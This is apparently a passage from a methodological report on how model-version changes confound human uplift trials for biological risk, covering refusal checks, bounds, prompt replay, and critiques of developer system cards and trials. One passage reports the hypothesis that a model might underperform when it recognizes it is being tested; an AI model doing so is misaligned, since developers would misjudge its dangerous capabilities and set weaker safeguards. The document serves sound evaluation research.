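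These tests can detect changes that are too small to see in participants' scores. By the rough reasoning used earlier for the GPT-4 study, if each refusal removes all the uplift on one answer, refusals on an extra 10% of answers would reduce an uplift of 0.88 points by about 0.09. With a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting that difference in participants' scores would take more than 7,000 participants per arm, while detecting the rise in refusals takes 280 automated responses.

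Refusal counts also depend on how researchers define a refusal. In the GPT-4 study, OpenAI's text search and its classifier gave very different counts. A team should use one method throughout. Someone should also read a sample of the responses, because a vague answer may be no more useful than a refusal.

### What the tests miss

All of these tests can miss a change if participants and test prompts reach the model in different ways. A company might tighten its filters for some accounts, or send part of its traffic to a smaller model at busy times. A test run at 7 a.m. from the researchers' own account would not detect either change.

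Test exchanges are also much shorter than real use. Participants in the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, many of them presumably follow-up questions. A test of first replies will not detect that a model has become more cautious late in a long conversation, or that its search tool has started to return worse results. Chauvin and colleagues' method examines only the first token, so it could miss an adjustment that makes answers shorter without changing how they begin.

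Comparing later answers with the first day's cannot show that the first day's model was the right one. If the company had already replaced the snapshot, all later answers would match the wrong baseline. A non-significant result may also mean only that the sample was too small to detect a change, as with Zhang and colleagues' check on Opus 4.

Participants may not notice when a model changes. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in historical photographs with the help of a facial recognition model, and to judge after each task whether the model had changed since the last one. They were right 48.87% of the time, about the same as guessing, even though the newer model returned about 20 search results on average and the older one nearly 400. They nevertheless rated the newer model as more accurate, without knowing which one they were using.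 People may notice a sudden rise in a chatbot's refusals more easily, but this experiment gives little reason to rely on participants to report version changes.

### When to pause

A team that tests the model every day needs a stricter threshold than 5%. Over 39 sessions, independent tests at that level would have about an 86% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 39 lowers that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of responses needed in the refusal example from 140 to about 295.

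*Behavioral Fingerprints* uses e-values, which are designed for repeated testing. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if the model hasn't changed. Researchers can multiply the scores from successive days, and if the model stays the same, the running product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often they check it. Evidence of a small, lasting change can therefore build up over several days, even if no single day's test is conclusive.

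The rule for pausing should name the threshold and the person who applies it. That person should not see participants' scores, or the decision to pause could depend on the results. One reasonable rule is to repeat the test with new responses as soon as a result crosses the threshold and, if the second result also crosses it, to postpone new sessions for every group, including the control arms. Postponing only the treatment arms would put them on a different schedule from the control arms.

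The team can then ask the company what happened, but it should not count on an answer. Chauvin and colleagues contacted several companies about suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details. If the company restores the earlier version, the study can continue as planned. Otherwise, the team can treat the remaining sessions as a second phase, with a new set of reference answers and the same proportions of experts, students, treatment and control as before.

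Some studies cannot pause when the model version changes. Active Site's participants had to keep cell cultures alive between sessions, and a week's delay could have ruined their work. In a trial like that, the better rule is to continue, record the date of the change and follow the analysis plan for new releases.

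## Checking a finished study for a version confound

After a study ends, researchers can't add a bridging arm on the original dates, but the existing data may still show whether the groups used different model versions and how much that could matter. Anyone with the published paper can tabulate the versions and calculate bounds on the expertise gap. The other checks require participants' transcripts or access to both versions, so usually only the research team or the developer can do them. Several researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that uplift studies produce unusually detailed logs, which suit this kind of analysis. They thought it should supplement good design, not replace it.

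### Tabulating versions by group, arm and date

The analyst starts by counting how many people in each group used each version. For OpenAI's GPT-4 study, the counts are:

| | Internet only | Standard GPT-4 | Research version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Students | 25 | 25 | 0 |

To estimate the expertise gap on a model version, a study needs both experts and students who used that version, and both in the internet-only group. The two zeros in the table mean that one version had no experts and the other had no students, so this study can't estimate the gap on either version or the version effect in either group.

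Even a cell with many people in it can mislead if they chose their own version, as participants in Active Site's laboratory trial did. The analyst should note how people came to be in each cell, for example by random assignment or by choice. If a paper doesn't say which version a group used, the analyst should enter "unknown", even if the paper names only one product.

Dates need a table of their own. Suppose both groups used a public model that the company updated halfway through the study:

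| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with the model | 20 | 5 |
| Students with the model | 5 | 20 |

No cell is empty here, so the analyst can estimate the expertise gap in each period and average the two estimates. This removes the bias from the uneven schedule but makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the control arms followed the same schedule and scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error would rise from 0.8 to 1.0.

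### Comparing refusals, errors, answer length and lost time

If the table shows a difference in versions, the analyst can use the logs to check whether participants had different experiences with them. For each participant, the analyst counts refusals, measures the length of the model's answers, and adds up the time lost to failed requests. One reasonable measure of lost time is the time from a refusal until the next useful answer, or until the participant gives up and opens a search engine. The analyst counts technical errors separately, because a dropped connection is not evidence about safeguards.

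A group's total number of refusals doesn't show how they were spread across students. Thirty refusals among 25 students might mean about one each, or six each for five students who kept trying. In the second case, the refusals could hardly explain a low score across the whole group.

Differences in these measures don't necessarily come from the model version. Experts, for example, may get longer answers because they ask more detailed questions. The most useful evidence is each participant's first message, because they wrote it before seeing any of the model's answers. If experts and students open with similar questions but students get far more refusals, the version is the likely cause. This comparison can still mislead if the experts knew their model would not refuse and so asked more bluntly from the start.

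Correcting for refusals by excluding everyone who received one, or by adding the number of refusals to a regression, can make the bias worse, because refusals depend on the user's questions as well as on the version.

Suppose researchers randomly assign experts to two versions of a model that answer equally well, except that the standard version refuses precise questions. Half the experts ask precise questions, and they score 8 if the model answers and 7 if it refuses. The other half ask general questions, which both versions answer, and they score 6.

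| | Standard version | Research version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who ask precise questions | 7 (refused) | 8 |
| Experts who ask general questions | 6 | 6 |
| Average of all experts | 6.5 | 7 |
| Average of experts who met no refusal | 6 | 7 |

The true version effect is 0.5 points, all of it due to refusals. Leaving out the experts who met a refusal doubles the difference to 1 point instead of reducing it to zero, because the experts who remain on the standard version all asked general questions, while those on the research version include people who asked either kind. A regression that included refusals would have the same bias. In that regression, a refusal would also appear to raise a person's score by 1 point, because the people who met refusals were more skilled.

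Adjusting for the questions works better. The version effect is 1 point among experts who ask precise questions and zero among the rest, which gives the correct average of 0.5. The analyst should classify people by their first messages, because later messages may be reactions to refusals. This method still requires similar people on both versions, so it would not work for the GPT-4 study.

### Running both versions on the same questions

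Researchers can give both model versions the same questions, without participants, so that differences in what users ask don't affect the comparison. OpenAI compared ten responses from each treatment arm but did not match the questions. A good set of questions would include the study's own tasks and opening messages from both experts and students, since an expert's wording may trigger a filter that a student's does not. Each version should have the system prompt, tools and settings that its participants had, and the graders should not know which version wrote each answer.

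A single question is not enough, because refusals can be erratic. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a blog post by a biology researcher, reports that Claude Opus refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. In a later test with one question about preparing clinical samples, an expert scored Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%, while Opus 5.5 refused. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 85% at its maximum effort setting and 75% at a lower one. Each score is for one answer, so the 10-point difference could be chance, but it is a reason to match the effort settings.

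The questions also have to be hard enough. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of those who answer them. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide useful information and that recent progress was concentrated in the difficult tasks. Two versions could therefore get the same score on an easy test but differ considerably on harder work.

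The same gap in benchmark scores between two model versions can change uplift by different amounts, depending on how participants use the model. Suppose the standard version answers 60% of questions correctly and the research version 80%. If students accept the model's answer on half the questions and rely on the internet for the rest, the 20-point gap adds only 10 points to their scores. If experts use the model equally often but correct half of its mistakes, the gap adds only 5 points to theirs.

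The bias can also go the other way, because models with nearly equal benchmark scores could differ greatly in uplift. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) asked five AI agents to choose the next step in 20 real laboratory projects. GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35. In a five-hour session, a participant could get about 60 answers from Astra but only about 8 from Opus. Reilly and colleagues also found that one-sentence hints brought out knowledge that the agents had not used on their own. A novice would not know what hint to give, though an expert might give one without thinking about it.

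Most biology benchmarks test the model with questions that experts wrote in technical language. Active Site argues in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that people often treat the scores as predictions of how much the model would help novices, who may not know what to ask and may not recognize a wrong answer. A benchmark gap between two versions may therefore predict the version effect better for experts than for students.

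### The reanalysis of the Active Site trial

Active Site's trial had no expert group, so it did not have the kind of version confound in OpenAI's study. But its finding of no significant uplift raised a similar question about whether the novices failed because laboratory work takes practice or because the mid-2025 models gave them bad advice. If bad advice was the cause, a later model version might produce more uplift.

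In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' transcripts, lab notebooks and other records (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They concentrated on one step of a task in which participants assembled two pieces of DNA: choosing the right fragments from a set of 17 and finding a suitable method for joining them, before starting at the bench. They picked this step because everything afterward depended on it, a model with enough context should have been able to give correct advice, and the notebooks showed what each person did. These are good criteria for deciding where to look in a large set of transcripts. METR (2026), which was involved in setting up the trial, listed among the problems still to solve how to find the models' mistakes in hundreds of pages of conversation.

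In the LLM arm, 60 of the 77 participants requested materials for the task. Active Site recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. This coding made work at the bench seem like the main obstacle, because only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore recoded the step by what each person used in their last attempt.

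| Participants in the LLM arm | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not separately coded | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

Only 29 of the 60 people could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them (41%) did. Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on the bench success rate, because those who started with the wrong fragments might have failed later anyway. The 29 may also have been more careful or capable than the other 31, in which case their success rate would overstate how well the whole group would have done with good advice.

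The recoding shows that many participants failed before their manual skill could matter. It does not show that the models' mistakes reduced uplift, since uplift also depends on how people did without a model. Active Site reported that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates, but that was based on the original coding. The LLM arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps Active Site tracked across its tasks, all except completing this DNA task. An analyst would have to recode the internet arm's notebooks in the same way to see whether people without a model chose the wrong fragments less often.

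Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several serious mistakes that mid-2025 models made. The older models performed much worse on badly written prompts. If novices write more of these prompts than experts do, a newer model would help novices more, and the expertise gap would depend on the model version. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that future studies could find greater uplift. That seems likely for this step, but testing it would take another trial, and according to METR, four people worked on the first one for more than a year in dedicated roles.

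### Replaying prompts on the other version

Replaying participants' prompts is much cheaper than repeating a trial. The analyst sends the recorded messages to the other model version and grades its answers by the same criteria. OpenAI could do this by giving the experts' messages to the standard GPT-4 and counting the refusals. That count would help estimate the version effect among experts better than the students' refusal rate, which is the best substitute outsiders have.

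First messages are easy to replay, but later ones are harder. The analyst can give the other version the original conversation up to some point and ask for the next reply. The conversation will then contain the original model's mistakes, which the other version may repeat. Alternatively, the other version can answer the participant's messages from the beginning. Its replies will soon differ from the originals, and a message such as "try your second suggestion" may no longer make sense.

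Replaying the prompts on the original version too would show how much its answers vary by chance. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out that this may be impossible because companies keep updating their models. It also notes that many chatbots carry information from one conversation to the next, so the transcript of a single chat may be incomplete. Missing files cause a similar problem. In Active Site's LLM arm, 60% of participants uploaded images for the models to analyze, and a replay without those images would be a different test.

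Replay also can't show what people would have asked next. Suppose the model refuses a student's question, and the student rewords it five times and gives up. If the research version answers the first message, replay shows that the student would have received an answer. But the student might then have asked ten useful questions, or misunderstood the answer and wasted an hour. We can't tell which from the transcript, because the student's remaining messages are rewordings that would not have been needed.

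Replaying a participant's messages to another model version can bias the comparison in either direction, because the participant wrote the later messages after seeing the original model's replies. The other version may look too good if those messages include important facts the participant had already discovered, or too bad if they are confused because of the original model's errors. A participant who expected refusals may also have avoided the questions on which the two versions differ most, so the replay would not include them.

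One possible remedy is to have an AI agent play the participant and write new follow-up questions. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested using agents in pilot studies to find faults in a task before people attempt it. Paskov and colleagues caution that agents may not behave like people and should not replace human participants. An analyst could first have the simulated participant use the original model version and check whether its questions and scores resemble those of the real participants.

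Replay works best for a narrow step with an answer that graders can check, such as choosing DNA fragments. Even then, a correct step doesn't guarantee success in the whole task. *No. 033* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track* (Torres, 2026) summarizes a test of DNA assembly in which leading models got individual steps right but failed to combine them into valid protocols.

### Calculating bounds

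Even when no experts used the standard version, the analyst can still bound their uplift. OpenAI's graders gave scores from 1 to 10, so experts with the standard GPT-4 would have averaged between 1 and 10. If experts without a model averaged 5, for example, the standard version's uplift for experts would be between −4 and 5 points. Subtracting the students' uplift of 0.25 puts the expertise gap between −4.25 and 4.75.

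This range is 9 points wide regardless of the control average or the number of participants. It is too wide to be very useful, but it shows that any narrower range depends on assumptions.

Two fairly mild assumptions narrow it considerably:

- The standard version did not leave experts worse off than the internet alone, so their uplift was at least 0.
- The research version helped experts at least as much as the standard one would have, so their uplift on the standard version was at most 0.88.

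Together these assumptions put the expertise gap on the standard version between −0.25 and 0.63, so the experts' gain could have been anywhere from slightly smaller than the students' to considerably larger. The first assumption could be wrong if refusals wasted enough of the experts' time, and the second could be wrong if the research version came from a weaker checkpoint.

These bounds do not allow for chance. With the standard deviation of 1.5 points assumed earlier, a cautious 95% interval would extend from about −1.1 to 1.8. A larger study would narrow this interval, but no further than −0.25 to 0.63.

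Evidence from a replay could narrow the range further. Suppose it showed that the standard version would have refused to help with at most 30% of the experts' answers. If refusals were the only difference between the versions and each refusal removed no more than the average uplift per answer, the version effect would be at most 0.26 points (30% of 0.88). The expertise gap would then be between 0.37 and 0.63, before allowing for chance. A gap in that range would favor the experts, but only if both of these stronger assumptions were true.

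Bounds can also show how much the result of the Active Site DNA task might have changed with better advice. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 used the wrong fragments or method, and 12 of the other 29 succeeded. If all 60 had used the right fragments and method, those 12 would presumably still have succeeded. The 31 who used the wrong ones might all have failed anyway, or all succeeded, so the total would have been between 12 and 43. If they had succeeded at the same 41% rate as the other 29, the total would have been about 25, roughly twice the actual number.

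Analysts often have to rely on specialists' judgment to decide which version effects are plausible, but that judgment can be wrong. In a companion study to Active Site's trial, subject-matter experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet arm and 27% of the LLM arm would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They expected completion to be 15 percentage points higher in the LLM arm, but it was about 1 point lower. Chance may explain part of the error, since so few people finished, but the forecasts for both arms were too high.

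An analyst who uses such judgments should collect them from people who haven't seen the results, and use a wide range. Reporting the tipping point, the version effect at which the expertise gap would disappear, also lets readers who disagree with the specialists draw their own conclusions.

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Table of versions by group, arm and date | Which comparisons have no data behind them | How large the bias is |
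| Refusals, errors, answer length and lost time | Whether the groups had different experiences with the model | Whether the version or the users' questions caused the difference |
| Same questions to both versions | How the versions differ when the questions are identical | How much that difference changes people's scores |
| Recoding a step from notebooks and transcripts | How many people failed before a later step could matter | Whether they would have finished the task with better advice |
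| Replay of recorded prompts | Whether the other version answers those messages better | What people would have asked and done next |
| Bounds from the limits of the score | The range of expertise gaps that the data allow without further assumptions | In most cases, which group gained more |
| Bounds from plausible version effects | Which conclusions hold throughout a stated range | Whether the true version effect lies in that range |

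## When the tested model is not the released one

Replays and bounds help relate two versions within one study. Developers face a similar problem when every participant used the same research version but customers later get a different one. Such a study can have no version confound, but its results can still be wrong for the released product.

### What carries over to the deployed version

A deployed model usually shares most of its training with the research version that participants used, so the two should have most of their factual knowledge in common. Their refusals and filters differ by design. The developer may also have continued training, added tools or raised the reasoning budget since the study, any of which can change what the model can do.

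If "final" means the released model with its safeguards off, the difference between the two versions has two parts for any group of participants:

U(deployed) − U(research)

= [U(final) − U(research)] + [U(deployed) − U(final)]

= capability change + safeguard effect

Safeguards usually reduce uplift, but changes in capability between the tested and released models can raise or lower it. Suppose a study finds that non-experts gain 15 points from an early helpful-only model. Later training and better tools add 6 points, and safeguards take away 4. Customers then gain 17 points from the released product, and someone who gets past the safeguards gains 21. The study's figure of 15 is too low for both.

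Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so researchers could apply results from a trial of the final Mythos 5.1 to Fable 5.1 without correcting for later training. They would need to correct only for the effect of the safeguards. They would have to estimate that effect for the relevant group, because experts' questions are more likely to trigger a filter.

### When a result without safeguards is not an upper limit

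People often treat the uplift from a helpful-only model as the most the released model could provide. For ordinary customers, this is true only if the safeguards remove at least as much uplift as later changes add. For someone who steals the weights or gets past the safeguards, it is true only if the model has not become more capable since the study.

Removing refusal training does not guarantee the highest score. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic reports that the final models did better than their helpful-only variants on a long virology task. The models did this task without human participants, so the result does not prove that the final models would have given people more uplift. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 is another reason to doubt that helpful-only models always score highest, because it sometimes refused or did poorly on sensitive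 tasks.

Later snapshots are not always stronger. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4 reached Anthropic's threshold of 1 on a task about training a simulated four-legged robot, while the final model's best score was 0.35. Anthropic found that some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so it compiled the scores of all the snapshots into one report for its decision-makers. This is a sensible precaution for automated tests, which are easy to repeat, but human trials can rarely do the same because each additional snapshot needs its own group of participants.

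Allowing a model more attempts at each question can also raise its performance with no change in weights. On a set of unusual biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because a malicious user could not tell which answers were correct. That is a fair point about novices, but a specialist might recognize a good answer, so extra attempts could help experts more and widen the gap between them and novices.

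The estimate is also uncertain. If 10 people gain an average of 15 points from a model, the true average gain from that same version may be well above 15. A developer who wants a cautious upper limit should start from the top of the confidence interval and add an allowance for later improvements.

The upper-limit assumption is reasonable when participants use the final weights, have at least the tools and reasoning budget that customers will get, and encounter no refusals. Even then, it applies only until the model is next updated.

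### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 is an important test of the assumption because it influenced which safeguards the company used. Average scores were 25% in the control group, 42% in the Sonnet 4 group and 63% in the Opus 4 group. Anthropic calculated the uplift ratios mentioned earlier, 1.70 and 2.53, from these scores. Deloitte graded the plans, and every participant made at least one critical error.

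The system card doesn't identify which Opus 4 snapshot the trial used. Anthropic says near the start that results come from the final, deployed model unless it specifies otherwise, but it describes the trial's model as Claude "with safeguards removed". Elsewhere it says it uses a helpful-only model for uplift studies when one is available. The participants therefore probably had a helpful-only version of Opus 4, but a reader cannot tell how close its weights were to those of the released model.

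Anthropic says more clearly that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot, which was "likely less capable". This creates a version confound in the comparison between models, because the 21-point difference between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 includes both the difference between the models and the effect of using an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.

The confound matters because Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards and Sonnet 4 without them. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable, which means a score of 70% with this control group. Users of the released Sonnet 4 would have had to score 28 points higher than users of the early snapshot to reach that limit, and 21 points higher to match users of Opus 4. Improvements of that size between snapshots of one model seem unlikely, so the decision about Sonnet 4 was probably sound on this evidence. Anthropic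 planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

Opus 4 was much closer to the limit, 7 points below it. The margin of error was 13 points for both its group and the control group. Treating those errors as independent gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 4.4 for the ratio. Anthropic said it could not rule out the need for ASL-3 and applied the safeguards as a precaution. That was better than relying on the ratio of 2.53 being below the limit of 2.8, especially since nobody outside the company can check which snapshot produced the 2.53.

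A separate problem is that no model could have reached the trial's upper threshold. Anthropic said that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, but as *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out, five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Because scores could not exceed 100%, the highest possible ratio was 4.

### How developers describe the version they tested

Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, is worded more specifically than its earlier cards but is inconsistent. In the summary of its risk findings, Anthropic says it ran all the evaluations in that part of the card on the final snapshot. A few pages later, it says participants in the human-run tests generally used an "earlier (but representative)" helpful-only snapshot. Some automated biology scores also came from the earlier version because the final one refused too often. Someone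 who read only the summary would attribute these results to the wrong version.

Anthropic could test whether the earlier snapshot was representative by giving it and the final model the same difficult tasks. It would also need to specify which of the final model's abilities the snapshot is meant to represent, because a snapshot could match the final model's knowledge of biology and still be worse at spotting its own errors.

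| Trial | How the developer describes the version | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Claude with safeguards removed | Which snapshot participants used |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | An earlier, probably less capable snapshot | How much less capable it was |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Generally an earlier but representative helpful-only snapshot | Who used something else, and how closely the snapshots matched |
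| Amazon, July 2026 | A pre-release frontier model | Which product it became |
| Beam, November 2026 | A pre-launch checkpoint | Which stage of training it came from |

OpenAI and Google offer less wording to compare because recent human trials are rare. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. It evidently did not count OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o studies from the year before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still described Anthropic as the only developer that ran expert uplift trials. For GPT-5, it lists expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model for dangerous abilities, instead of an uplift trial. OpenAI's GPT-4o study at least named the version without refusals as a separate condition, so readers could tell it from the ordinary model.

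### The Beam trial

The AI company Reflection's first model, Beam, is open-weight. Reflection wanted to know whether releasing it would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one source of evidence, a trial that compared Beam with Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

Twenty people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education had five hours to write a plan for a hypothetical biological task. Ten could use only a pre-launch checkpoint of Beam, and the other ten could use only Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning setting. Reflection hid the models' names behind aliases, which kept a model's reputation from affecting people's trust or effort. A specialist scored the final plans on 14 weighted criteria.

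The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nearly all of the difference came from one Kimi user who scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, so the median was zero in both groups.

Reflection calls the result evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam, though it says the difference was not statistically significant. Two successes against one are very weak evidence of any advantage. Reflection's other conclusion, that neither model gives novices material uplift, is also too strong. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not measure uplift directly. The low scores do limit how large the average uplift could have been in this sample, because a control group could not have scored below zero. But one high score among ten Kimi users is compatible with a true rate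 among novices of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

Beam also refused more often in automated tests, rejecting 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 rejected no more than 35.9%. The two models scored almost the same on practical virology questions (52% for Beam and 50.5% for Kimi), but Kimi scored 10 percentage points higher on a test of advanced biology. If Beam did help participants less, refusals could be part of the reason.

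This matters more for an open-weight model than for one behind a company's filters, because anyone who downloads Beam can retrain it to refuse less. So a trial of a checkpoint that still refuses can't give an upper limit on what the released weights could do. A helpful-only version of Beam would have been better for estimating that limit.

The stage at which Reflection took the checkpoint could also matter. Part of Beam's training transferred the behavior of a separate safety model into Beam. During reinforcement learning, that model's refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while its helpfulness on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. The next stage combined the safety model with a more capable one, which reversed about half of the first change and most of the second. Checkpoints taken a few weeks apart could therefore differ in how often they refuse participants' requests.

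### Amazon's retest after mitigation

Amazon's CBRN study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, is a better example of how to connect a trial with a product. It tested a model before release, and participants knew the model only by an alias. Amazon says the findings informed its safeguards and do not describe the deployed model. It counted uplift as material only if the model significantly improved both new plans and revisions of existing ones, by at least 10% of the scoring scale. Only the radiological domain met that standard.

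Amazon then added adversarial examples to the model's training and updated the content moderation system. When it retested the model with the same framework, the results no longer exceeded the thresholds.

Retesting after mitigation is good practice, but Amazon describes the retest in one sentence and does not give the number of participants. This number matters because Amazon's standard requires statistical significance. The original radiological test had 120 participants in three groups, and a much smaller retest could fall below the threshold merely because it lacked the power to detect the same uplift. A better criterion for a retest meant to show safety would be that the whole confidence interval lies below the level of concern.

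Amazon also does not say whether the moderation system was active during the retest. If it was, the result applies to customers but not to someone who stole the weights, because the stolen model would include the new training but not the external moderation system. A retest with the moderation system off, followed by an automated check of what that system blocks, would have separated the effect of the training from the effect of moderation.

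### Comparing one model generation with the next

Developers often want to know whether uplift is rising over time. The simplest method is to compare the results of successive trials, but this confounds changes in the model with everything else that changed between trials. The participants are different people, and the tasks, scoring rules, tools and even the control arm's search engines may also differ.

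The developers' thresholds also use different baselines. Anthropic's 2025 card measures success against what people could do with the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's framework uses those available in 2021. The same model could therefore provide more uplift by OpenAI's definition than by Anthropic's.

Opus 4 has two uplift ratios that are easy to confuse. The planning trial gave 2.53, while Anterola and colleagues report 1.82 from a series of expert trials, based on raw scores for laboratory protocols. Within the expert series, uplift rose slightly, from 1.82 to 1.97 with the later Opus 4.5, but anyone who compared the 1.97 with the 2.53 would conclude that it had fallen.

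Opus 4.6 then seemed to break the trend, since Anthropic judged it slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and its users made more critical errors. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this dip may be an elicitation artifact, meaning the test failed to bring out what the model could do. For example, a model might underperform if it recognizes that it is being tested. They also note that the trials were small and the estimates have no confidence intervals, so both the earlier rise and the dip could be noise.

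Noise seems the simplest explanation, because the rise from 1.82 to 1.97 was only 8%. But elicitation problems can occur between model generations. On one of Anthropic's suites of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, below the older Claude Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic suggested this might be partly because it had optimized the prompts and settings for the older model.

A small change in the test can reverse the ranking of two models. Anthropic recently updated its version of a virology benchmark to support newer models' reasoning settings. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version but trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one.

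Papers that compare earlier studies can introduce errors. A table by Anterola and colleagues lists the RAND study's finding of no significant uplift under GPT-4o, which the table dates to August 2024. RAND's models were from summer 2023, so GPT-4o can't have been one of them. The Amazon paper describes the RAND study as a test of GPT-4. RAND did not name its models, so neither label should be used in a trend.

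Researchers can make trends more reliable by giving one arm of each new trial the previous model. If they had tested Opus 4.6 alongside Opus 4.5, with new participants randomly assigned to each, differences in recruitment and scoring could not have explained the dip. The virology trial of Claude Mythos Preview may have used this approach. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card, Mythos Preview users averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 users. But the highest average score, 0.68, came from a condition labeled "agentic", so better tools may account for some of the improvement.

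Regrading earlier results is easier but only partly solves the problem. When Deloitte updated its scoring rules for the Claude 4 trial, Anthropic also reported a ratio of 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 under the new rules. This removes the difference in scoring, but the participants still came from separate rounds of recruitment. Reporting each arm's average score alongside the ratio also helps, because a low-scoring control group can make the ratio look large.

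### When to repeat the human study

Repeating a human trial for every release is impractical. Anthropic published the card for Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after releasing Fable 5, while the Active Site trial took more than a year of work. Another trial also uses up scarce experts and may teach more people dangerous information. With only ten people per group, its results may be too noisy to be useful.

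The case for repeating trials is that automated tests are a poor substitute. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing evaluations provide limited information and that physical studies with people are probably necessary to settle doubts about laboratory work. Epoch AI also found that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biorisk tests, so these tests may no longer distinguish one version from the next.

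Under its current policy, Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable for a single small update, but several small updates can add up to a large one. Anthropic warned in the Opus 4 card that gradual changes can hide the crossing of an important threshold. Developers should therefore compare each release with the last version tested in an uplift trial, not with the release just before it.

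The appropriate response depends on what changed and on the question that the original study answered:

| Change since the study | For uplift without safeguards | For uplift from the deployed version |
|---|---|---|
| Different filters, with the same weights and tools | Note | Refusal check, then a new study if the filters now treat much of the task differently |
| New snapshot of the same model | Benchmark check | Benchmark and refusal checks |
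| Larger reasoning budget or better tools | Benchmark check with the new settings | Benchmark and refusal checks with the new settings |
| New ability to do much of the task without the user | New study, unless the developer already assumes high uplift | New study |

Fable 5's August filter update belongs in the first row. The update could change the answers to a large share of participants' questions in a study of the product, but a study of what the model could do without safeguards would only need to note it.

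A benchmark check should use difficult tasks and run both versions several times. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared a larger and a smaller version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 on a coding task, with 52 runs for each combination of model and agent software. The larger model was better on average, but the smaller one would have scored higher in 28% of comparisons that used one run of each. Detecting the difference reliably took about 21 runs. Other tests may need more or fewer, so a developer should measure the variation between runs before choosing how many to do.

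If the check finds an improvement, the developer should ask whether it could change a decision. In the Claude 4 trial, Sonnet 4's users were 28 points below Anthropic's acceptable limit, so a modest benchmark gain would not have justified a new trial. Opus 4's users were only 7 points below the limit, so almost any clear gain would have justified one. A benchmark gain can translate into a larger or smaller gain for people, so the developer should set a generous margin before seeing the scores.

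A developer whose model is close to a threshold can also skip the new trial and apply the stricter safeguards, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. More evidence about the model's capability then matters less, and money for human studies may be better spent on testing whether the safeguards work.

That option is weaker for open-weight models, because the developer cannot recall the weights or stop others from removing refusals and adding tools. Reflection could not have relied on a later study to correct a mistake about Beam. A larger trial, with a helpful-only version and a control group without AI, should take place before the weights are public.

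## Reporting the model version

Readers can't take into account whether a trial tested the released model or an early checkpoint unless the researchers report it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave even more basic facts about an uplift study unclear, such as whether participants had a day or a week. Of the 16 studies that their interviewees discussed, nine were public, four were under review, and three would probably stay unpublished for security or commercial reasons.

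Paskov and colleagues nevertheless consider documentation one of the more tractable problems. Unlike intervention fidelity, it is familiar from other kinds of trials, and the usual remedies still largely work. In medicine, the main remedy is a shared reporting standard.

### What existing standards require

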